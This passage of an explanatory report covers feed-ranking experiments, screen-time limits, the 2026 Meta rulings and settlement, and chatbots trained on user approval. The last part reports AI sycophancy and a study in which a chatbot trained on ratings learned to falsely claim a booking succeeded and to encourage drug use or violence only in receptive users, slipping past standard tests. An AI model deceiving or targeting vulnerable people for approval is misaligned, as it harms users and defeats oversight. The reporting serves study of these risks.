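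Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this method to five algorithms, three platforms and six months around the 2024 election. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents or leave people better informed. Expert judges evaluated the entries, and three made it into the experiment. The team added two more, which use text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google:

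- Uprank Bridging moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic does the same, and also moves down insults, threats, scapegoating and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable.
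- Add News inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

Participants installed a Chrome extension on a desktop or laptop computer. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension fetched the first posts the platform had picked for them (50 on Reddit and X, 45 on Facebook) and sent the text to the researchers' server. One of the five algorithms rearranged the list, and the browser displayed the new version. Ads and posts without text stayed where they were. The control group's posts were also sent to the server but came back in their original order. The server waited half a second before responding to any group, so that differences in loading speed would not affect how much each group used the sites. All participants first used the platform's own ranking for at least two weeks, as a baseline.

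About 17,000 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. Dropout was about the same in every group, so it probably did not bias the comparison, but the sample was 62% Democratic and included only people who did a good share of their browsing on a computer.

The table gives the estimated effects, with those that are significant at the 5% level in bold.

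| Algorithm | Polarization (SD) | Quality of experiences (SD) | Well-being (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | +0.003 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.013 | **−0.46** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | **−0.51** |
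| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.016 | **−0.38** | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.003 | **−0.37** | **+0.32** |

#### Polarization

A fall of 0.027 SD would move the median participant by about one percentile. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, which left more than 95% of it in place. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the algorithms reversed about two and a half years of growth.

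The result is statistically fragile. Its p-value is about 0.02, and the researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, so it would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. But all five estimates point in the same direction, four of the five algorithms were designed specifically to reduce polarization, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. The algorithms therefore probably reduced polarization slightly.

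Add News was designed to improve people's knowledge of current events, but it had no detectable effect on that knowledge. It did at least as well on polarization as any of the algorithms designed to reduce it.

#### Time on each platform

The time figures in the bottom row probably describe only the two bridging algorithms. They match the averages for those two almost exactly, even though Diverse Approval had roughly the opposite effects. A simple average of the five separate estimates would be −0.29 minutes for Facebook and +0.13 for X. These have the same signs as the bottom-row figures, but the increase on X is less than half as large.

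One would expect a decrease from interfering with a feed that a company has tuned for engagement, so the increase on X is more surprising. With the two bridging algorithms, people on X also liked, shared and otherwise engaged more, so they weren't just taking longer to read wordier posts. Stray and colleagues infer that some platforms could become better for society without losing engagement. X may simply have tuned its ranking less well than Facebook.

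The results are less encouraging for Facebook, where people spent an average of 5.6 minutes a day in the monitored browser. A loss of 0.37 minutes is a drop of almost 7%. The extra time people spent on a competitor's site would hardly make up for that loss to Meta, which approves ranking changes for tiny gains in visits.

#### Experiences and well-being

In surveys, people reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something "bad for the world". Their answers got slightly worse overall, mostly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. News about a bitter election can be unpleasant, as can posts that contradict people's beliefs. Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts that people may have wanted to see.

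This is the reverse of the problem with ranking by stated preferences, which gave Twitter users a more pleasant feed but cut the number of posts from their political opponents. People may not enjoy some of the content that makes them less hostile to the other side. This conflict is avoidable, since "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization without making users' experiences significantly worse. Northwestern University (2026) also reports an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users. A feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

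The five algorithms had no detectable average effect on well-being, which participants rated by how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The estimate was −0.003 SD, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to +0.03, so the study rules out all but a very small average benefit from making these changes on a computer.

### Why the real effects could be larger

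Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a small minority of users. The 2020 study included 23,000 Facebook users, about one in 9,000 of the site's active American adults, and only some of them got the chronological feed. No publisher would have changed a headline for so few people, so the experiments could not measure how publishers respond to a new ranking algorithm. That response matters because the clearest damage from Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking came from publishers and political parties that changed what they posted. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the 2020 study.

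Friends' feeds also stayed the same, so someone with a chronological feed still saw whatever their friends had found in ranked feeds and shared. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects because less polarized people share less polarizing posts.

Kalra's estimates suggest roughly how much this could add. On the Indian platform, seeing 1% fewer toxic posts led people to share 0.16% fewer. If less sharing reduced everyone's exposure proportionally, the total reduction would be 1 + 0.16 + 0.16² + …, or about 1.19%, which is about a fifth more than the original effect. The calculation leaves out professional creators, who may respond much more strongly than ordinary users because they make money from reach.

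The browser extensions also can't change feeds on phones. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the monitored browser, while half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. For those people, the algorithms probably changed less than a tenth of what they saw. The platforms also still chose most of the posts available to the algorithms. The studies on Facebook and TipTop changed the feed itself, so phone use doesn't explain their null results.

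### Why they could still be small

The simplest explanation for a small effect is that ranking has little influence on the outcome. Posts with links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. People also heard about the election from television, campaigns, family and coworkers, and most had been loyal to the same party for years.

A platform-wide change would not necessarily do more good either. A chronological feed gives the most exposure to whoever posts most often, so if everyone had one, publishers would have a reason to post much more. The rise in untrustworthy content in the 2020 study occurred before anyone had adapted this way.

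Experiments on individual users can't settle how much creators and friends matter. A better test would give different ranking systems to whole cities or countries for a year or more, and track what creators post as well as how users feel. Only the platforms could currently run such a test.

### Is ranking what harms users?

The experiments are good evidence that engagement ranking increases use. Time spent or engagement fell when Facebook, Instagram and TipTop removed personalized ranking, and rose when X users turned it on. Ranking also changes what people see, and at least on X it changed whom they followed and some of their beliefs.

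Experiments that replaced the ranking algorithm give very little support to the claim that ranking is what makes users unhappy. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the margin of error for people who left the ranked feed rules out an average gain in well-being of more than about 0.03 SD. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook altogether improved mood by 0.060 SD. The platforms and survey questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit of leaving comes from something other than the order of posts.

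The question is still open for teenagers and for apps built around pictures and short videos. The experiments that measured well-being involved adults on X, Facebook and Reddit. The browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also couldn't move photos or videos without text. If a ranking system keeps showing a 14-year-old girl idealized bodies, it could harm her in ways these studies wouldn't detect.

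A chronological option would probably do little for the mood or politics of adults who already use these platforms. They would still follow all the accounts that ranking had led them to, and on Facebook they might see more misinformation.

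## Limits on use, from voluntary timers to the 2026 Meta judgment

Changing the order of posts has done little for adults' well-being, and most people don't want to quit an app. A third approach is to limit use. A timer, a break reminder or an overnight lockout reduces the hours someone spends on a feed without changing what the feed maximizes. Platforms offered such tools voluntarily for years, with little effect. In August 2026, judgments in two American courts required Meta to limit teenagers' use.

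### Limits that people set for themselves

Limits make sense if people use apps more than they think they should. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measures this overuse. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today makes people want to use it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use it more today than they would have chosen in advance.

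About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other. One paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The other let them set a daily limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and people usually could not override a limit once they reached it.

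The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Some of their original use was apparently habit, which weakened after a few weeks of using the apps less.

The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting tool. This is hard to reconcile with revealed preference, because people whose choices already match what they want have no reason to pay to restrict those choices.

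From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use. They start with the 22 minutes a day that people cut when they could set limits. In their model, using an app less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further, for a total reduction of 48 minutes a day. More than half of the estimate comes from this habit effect, but in the experiment the effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, perhaps because some people lost motivation. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that the limits completely eliminated self-control problems, so it would be too low if they didn't. The participants were also volunteers, studied in the first months of the pandemic.

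People in both treatments reported procrastinating less, losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly. The payments, which freed almost an hour a day, also improved concentration but did not significantly change happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. A study of this size could easily have missed an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook. Still, the clearest benefit was that people's use came closer to what they had intended.

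The surveys had walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal screen time, and the researchers think simply offering the tool would have had less effect. In a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recommend that policymakers consider measures that help people act on their long-run preferences. The tools platforms designed for teenagers were much weaker than the ones in this experiment.

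### Prompts that users can dismiss

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, a prompt that they can bypass or turn off. Its effect became public through faulty redactions in a lawsuit that Kentucky's attorney general filed in October 2024. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that in TikTok's own testing, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. This 1.4% drop is less than a tenth of the effect of the limits that adults had set for themselves.

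According to the complaint, TikTok's first measure of the tool's success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and reduced screen time was not among the measures. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the company planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. The 16% reduction in the *Digital Addiction* experiment would have exceeded that threshold.

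TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. The quotations may well be selective, since the state chose them to win a lawsuit, but the drop of a minute and a half is a test result, which is harder to take out of context.

TikTok's result probably means that the prompt didn't give teenagers long enough to reflect. A teenager can dismiss it in a second, with the next video waiting, whereas participants in the economists' experiment had to choose their limits the day before. The comparison is imperfect because adults who volunteer for a study of screen time probably care more about reducing it than most teenagers do. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that a break reminder sharply reduces use of a moreish feed, TikTok's result might instead mean that most teenagers wanted to keep watching.

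In 2021, Instagram launched Take a Break, a reminder that users had to turn on. It suggests a ten-minute pause once a session passes a set length. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote at the time that more than 90% of the teenagers who set the reminders kept them on.

He did not mention how few teenagers had set the reminders. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports testimony by George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's well-being team. His team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users turned on the reminder and then took a break, and a later review put the figure at 0.2%. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) cites an internal document that gives 1.8% at one point, possibly because of a different way of counting users. If two in 1,000 teenagers turn on a reminder and 90%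 of them keep it, fewer than two in 1,000 still have it on.

Volichenko testified that Instagram had considered turning the reminder on for everyone and rejected the idea because it would probably hurt its core metrics. But he agreed with Meta's lawyer that 0.2% amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers and that the company's statement about the tool had been accurate. He objected that the team's goal had not been ambitious enough.

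In late 2024, after dozens of states had sued, Meta made the reminder a default on its new teen accounts. It said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 kept the accounts' default restrictions. But they need a parent's permission to turn those restrictions off, and the figure does not measure how often they take a break. *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that a teenager who doesn't want a break can swipe the notification away.

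Instagram treated hidden like counts in much the same way. In tests called Project Daisy, hiding the counts reduced its revenue by about 1%, and in May 2021 it released the feature as a setting that users had to find for themselves. But there was less reason to strengthen this feature than to strengthen break reminders. Employees wrote in a slide for Zuckerberg about the tests, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Screenagers, the website of a documentary about teenagers and screens, quotes the slide from The Wall Street Journal.

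### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

In 2019, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban infinite scroll and autoplay and to set a default limit of 30 minutes a day on social media, but courts acted before Congress.

At the trial where Goodrow defended YouTube's billion-hour goal, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. blamed Instagram and YouTube for years of mental health problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Instagram Boss Grilled in Trial on Teen Use* (2026). In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found against both companies. TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* reports that the jury found Meta had knowingly designed its apps to be addictive to children and teenagers. Thousands of similar cases are pending. The verdict concerned one person's injuries, so it did not set rules for how feeds should work.

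The day before, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial on whether Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance and what Meta should do about it. On August 6 he ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Ortutay and Yu (2026) report that $420 million of this will pay for treatment for young people.

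According to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*, Biedscheid held that the platforms were a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. He refused New Mexico's request to order changes to the recommendation algorithms, although by that reasoning the obvious remedy would be to change what they optimize.

The advertising trade site PPC Land describes Biedscheid's reasons. He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also thought an order about ranking would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but may not run. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating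 the platforms as the factory, the posts and ads as its products, and the harm to children as its pollution.

The comparison to factory pollution works better for notifications than for ranking. A factory can often filter its smoke without changing what it makes, but a feed's product is a selection of posts. When that selection causes the harm, reducing the harm means changing the product.

His complaint about vagueness is stronger. Clicks, watch time, comments and survey answers have all turned out to be flawed measures, and an order to maximize teenagers' well-being would have required a measure that nobody has. But a court could order something narrower, such as setting the weight of one predicted action to zero or making a non-personalized feed the default. Either would be as easy to verify as a time limit, though his constitutional objection could still apply to both.

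He also left infinite scroll and autoplay in place. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, quotes him as writing that these features contribute to problematic use, but that regulating them across the industry requires action by a legislature or the executive. Ordering only Meta to remove them could have damaged its ability to compete.

Biedscheid did order several limits for users under 18 in New Mexico:

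- They may use Facebook and Instagram for at most 90 hours a month, counting both apps together.
- Meta must stop most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days.
- Meta must hide like counts unless a parent allows them.

The evidence for restricting notifications included a Meta presentation from 2020 that linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on Instagram.

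Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, so the cap would affect only the heaviest users. According to Meta's data, the 1% of New Mexico teenagers who used Facebook most spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. The cap is monthly, so someone could use the apps for ten hours a day for nine days before reaching it. PBS reports that Biedscheid set no deadline for the limits. Meta said it would appeal.

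### The August settlement

On August 17, four other states went to trial against Meta in federal court in Oakland, California. They accused it of misleading the public about how addictive and risky its apps were, and of collecting data from children under 13. The trial ended in its second week, when Meta settled with 51 attorneys general. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, entered the agreement as a consent judgment on August 26.

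PPC Land (2026) goes through the text and its exhibits. Meta denies the allegations and does not admit any wrongdoing. It will pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years. Another $5 billion depends mainly on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits. For teenagers, the main terms are:

| Feature | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Meta's apps | Two hours a day in total | Only a parent can loosen it |
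| Use from midnight to 6 a.m. | Blocked | Only a parent can loosen it |
| Notifications during school hours | Muted | A parent can adjust the hours |
| Like counts | Hidden | Only a parent can show them |
| Personalized ranking | On | A teenager or parent can turn it off |
| Autoplay | On | A teenager or parent can turn it off |

Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. These interruptions must become longer or more prominent as use continues. An independent auditor will receive data on how well they work, including separate figures for teenagers who average more than 60 and more than 90 minutes a day. If they work badly, Meta can decide whether to redesign them, as long as it documents its reasons.

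The two-hour limit excludes messaging, time spent in settings and videos at least 22 minutes long. Compilations of short clips don't qualify as long videos, and neither do videos that creators have padded with silence or a still image. Here is how a teenager's day might count:

| Activity | Minutes spent | Minutes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Watching Reels on Instagram | 75 | 75 |
| Messaging friends | 40 | 0 |
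| Watching one 25-minute video | 25 | 0 |
| Scrolling through Facebook | 45 | 45 |
| **Total** | **185** | **120** |

This teenager reaches the limit after just over three hours. The exclusions are mostly sensible, because conversations with friends are the use most likely to be good for people, and someone who picks a 25-minute video has probably chosen more deliberately than someone watching a stream of clips. But the exclusions also give Meta a reason to steer teenagers toward uncounted activities, so the agreement forbids it to suggest messaging, a long video or another of its apps when time runs out. Time on several accounts is added together if Meta can tell that they belong to the same teenager.

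The limits also depend on how well Meta tells teenagers from adults, because they would not apply to teenagers it mistakes for adults. If it has not assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that user as a teenager, whatever age the user stated. Within a year, it must reduce the share of 16- and 17-year-olds it mistakes for adults to 10% if it uses commercial age checks, or 14% if it uses its own.

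None of these terms governs what the default feed maximizes. Meta can still rank the posts in teenagers' feeds by predicted engagement and adjust the formula according to how often they return. The closest provision bars Meta from optimizing its algorithms with data from children under 13, who should not have accounts at all.

Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow or have friended, as an alternative to personalized ranking. It has to present the choice within ten days of identifying a new teen account, and again every 90 days unless the teenager turns off the reminders. It can't preselect or favor either option. More teenagers should switch when asked neutrally than when they have to find the setting in a menu. But engagement ranking remains the default, and defaults matter a lot on these apps, as Meta found when it tested hidden like counts.

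There are no results yet. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the interruptions and the feed option, and until late February 2027 to make most of the other changes.

### How much a time limit can fix

The two-hour limit is much stronger than TikTok's prompt because a teenager can't dismiss it. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model can give a rough idea of what a binding limit achieves, though they did not use it for this purpose.

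In the earlier example, a user wanted an average of five items per visit, and each was worth 0.5 more than the alternative use of the time. Moreish content made the user consume two more items on average, each of which lowered the visit's value by 1. The table shows how the value of a visit changes if a limit ends it after a fixed number of items.

| Feed | No limit | Limit of 10 items | Limit of 4 items |
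|---|---|---|---|
| No moreish content | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Moreish content | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The best possible limit for the moreish feed is four items. It raises the value of a visit from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain about a fifth as large as the user would get if the platform removed the moreish content. The gain is small because the user wants more items on some visits than on others, so a limit that cuts off unwanted items on one visit also cuts off wanted items on another. If the feed isn't moreish, a limit makes the user worse off.

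A platform that maximizes engagement within a limit could also make its content more moreish than it would without one. Without a limit, a user quits if the feed becomes too moreish. With a limit of four items, a visit would still be worth 0.4 even if every item were moreish, so the user would keep returning. Two hours a day is a looser limit than four items, so both effects would probably be weaker for most teenagers.

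The night block is easier to defend because the alternative at that hour is usually sleep, which is better for a teenager than scrolling. A block is also unlikely to backfire the way the celebrity bedtime videos did, since there is no feed to watch while it is on.

Many teenagers who reach Meta's limit will probably open TikTok, which ranks videos in a similar way, much as the adults who left Instagram in 2020 moved to other apps. To address this, the settlement includes stricter terms that take effect if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent rules, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily. Meta's limit will then tighten to 60 minutes per app, with the two-hour total still in place, and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta would also owe the states more money, provided that its most profitable rivals had to make comparable payments. Meta has publicly urged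 competitors to join, since teenagers would then have fewer apps without similar limits to switch to.

### Objections to the settlement

Some critics think the settlement targets the wrong thing. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified for the states, told Ortutay that it lets the company define harm. He compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day, and wanted Meta to address what it recommends to teenagers. He praised the rules on age checks, however, because they include targets and independent tests. Josh Golin, who runs the child safety group Fairplay, was disappointed that recommendation algorithms would stay on by default.

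Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal inadequate and said his state would continue toward trial, according to Expert Institute. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, considered the new commitments an improvement but pointed out that roughly 30% of the money was not guaranteed. Yaël Eisenstat is a former Meta employee whose research center had recently audited dozens of platforms' safety tools and found most of them lacking. She was more positive about the agreement, which she thought proved that stronger protections were technically possible.

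In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) replies that every settlement is a compromise and rarely satisfies advocacy groups. He is right that the states could not expect to get everything they wanted. A verdict might not have changed the ranking either, as New Mexico's experience showed.

The legal objection to regulating ranking is that choosing and ordering posts is a form of speech, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on its front page. American courts have not settled this. The day before Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds for minors were not protected speech. In April, Massachusetts' highest court had ruled that Section 230 does not protect Meta from a state's claims about its design. Until higher courts settle the question, time limits will be easier to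 impose than rules about ranking, because they apply equally to every post. They still restrict speech in one sense, since a 17-year-old who has reached a two-hour limit can't post about a protest or read the replies.

Other critics doubt the science. Biedscheid accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has a mental health problem they would not have without social media. Meta's expert disputed the analysis, but Biedscheid found that the Meta expert's own presentation of the data was incomplete. The estimate comes from a youth survey, so it has the usual weaknesses of observational evidence, and no randomized trial supports an effect that large on adolescents.

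The case for limits rests only partly on that estimate. *Digital Addiction* gives fairly good evidence that adults use these apps more than they want to, and teenagers probably have at least as much trouble stopping. This supports letting people set their own limits in advance. It is a weaker reason to impose the same two-hour limit on every teenager, including those who were using the apps as much as they intended.

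Florida's refusal to join could provide better evidence. If Meta does not apply the new limits there, researchers could compare how teenagers' sleep, mood and total screen time change in Florida and in other states after February 2027. Like Australia's ban, the limits would apply to whole groups of friends.

### European action on addictive design

The European Commission has gone further than the American courts in identifying ranking itself as part of the problem. On July 10, 2026, it issued preliminary findings that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook violates the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. PPC Land reports that the Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender systems. Of these four, Biedscheid restricted only notifications.

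The Commission has also charged TikTok under the same law with failing to protect children, according to The Next Web. The findings against Meta were still preliminary when the American settlement took effect in late August, so they did not yet require Meta to change its apps.

If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026, annualized, the maximum fine would be about $14 billion. That is more than the guaranteed part of the American settlement, which Meta will pay over ten years. A final decision could also force changes to the recommender. The Commission would then have to specify what those changes should achieve and how to measure it. Biedscheid cited the same problem when he did not order changes to the algorithms.

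## Chat assistants trained on user approval

A chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes its own replies, whereas a feed selects from other people's posts. The assistant's developer still has to decide which replies are good, and users' reactions are the easiest evidence to collect. Training on those reactions can produce sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving their answers. YouTube creators did something similar with clickbait when the site ranked videos by clicks.

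### How ratings shape replies

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it to imitate good replies written by people and by other models. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own replies to a prompt using several reward signals, and makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal is weighted, and the weighted total works much like a post's score in a feed.

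Suppose someone asks a chat assistant about a weak business plan. In this invented example, the main reward signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the chance of a thumbs-up is 0.5 for the frank reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the chance of a thumbs-up is added to the main reward with a weight of 0.25, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.925 to 0.825. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.5 to 1.3. The two replies score the same at a weight of 0.5, and the flattering one scores higher at any weight above that.

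A thumbs-up is the same kind of proxy as a like. Users usually give it right after reading the reply, before they have acted on the advice, and they often can't tell whether a confident answer is correct. But a like can only promote a post that already exists, and publishers and political parties had to work out what Facebook's 2018 ranking rewarded. Training on thumbs-ups changes the model that writes the replies, so nobody else has to adapt.

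### Chatbots selected for long conversations

Some companies optimized chatbots for engagement well before ChatGPT's problems with flattery. Chai, an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, already had millions of daily users in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these conversations longer.

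Researchers trained a second model, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size in most tests, to predict from past conversations whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one the second model rated most likely to keep the user talking. Conversations became up to 70% longer, although the chatbot itself was not retrained.

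In a 30-day test on new users, the researchers compared three things the second model could predict. One was whether the user would avoid pressing the button for a different reply, since pressing it is a sign of dissatisfaction. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot without the second model.

| What the second model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
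| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding annoying replies raised retention twice as much as prolonging conversations did, but barely lengthened conversations. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the reflective self decides whether to come back. It also fits the simpler explanation that new users leave when a chatbot keeps writing nonsense.

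Chai's 30% gain in retention is far larger than the 0.03% gains in sessions for which Instagram approves ranking changes, but Chai started from a much cruder product. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer because they enjoy the conversation, and did not measure how users felt afterward. The star ratings were not very informative either, since 84% were the maximum of four stars. Choosing the replies most likely to get four stars had no detectable effect on conversation length.

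### Learning which users to manipulate

The next year, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if a company trained the chatbot itself on its users' ratings. Two of them, Carroll and Dragan, had earlier simulated recommenders that shift people's tastes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model toward the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones.

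Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with software that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model reported the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in bad weather. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted to hear that these were fine.

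At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognize these users from context and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave everyone else sound advice.

Some invented numbers show why training favors this. Suppose that sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of ordinary users and 10% of the receptive ones, while encouragement gets one from 5% and 90%. Among 1,000 users, 20 of them receptive:

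| What the model does | Thumbs-ups from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-ups from 20 receptive users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 588 | 2 | 590 |
| Encourages everyone | 49 | 18 | 67 |
| Encourages only the receptive users | 588 | 18 | 606 |

A model that could not tell users apart would learn to give everyone sound advice. Personalization lets the model gain approval by giving harmful replies to the users who approve of them, much as personalization on TipTop sent abusive posts to the people who engaged with them. A company that compared only the totals would see a 2.7% improvement.

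The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the reservation and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were receptive, the trained model's scores on these tests were the same as the original's.

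The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The descriptions of the receptive users also hinted that they were gullible, though Williams and colleagues found the same result without telling the model this. The experiments used models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at recognizing vulnerable people or at keeping to its safety training. The study shows that approval can reward targeted manipulation and that a simple training method can teach a model to do it. It is still unknown how often real users give ratings that would have this effect, but a small minority of users would be enough.

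### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of the chatbot's memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

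OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment, and its accounts do not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reports that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. The newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

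#### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI first ran the model on fixed sets of questions testing areas such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then gave several candidate versions to a small number of users and compared the users' ratings, preferences and usage. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

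The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of approval it had used in training. The trial probably measured approval correctly, since the complaints after the launch came from ChatGPT's most vocal users and most people may have still liked the flattery. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, already discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

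People at OpenAI also talked with each new model before launch, in what they called vibe checks. OpenAI says some of these testers felt the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. That team found HH too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in the trial liked it.

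#### The rollback and the promises

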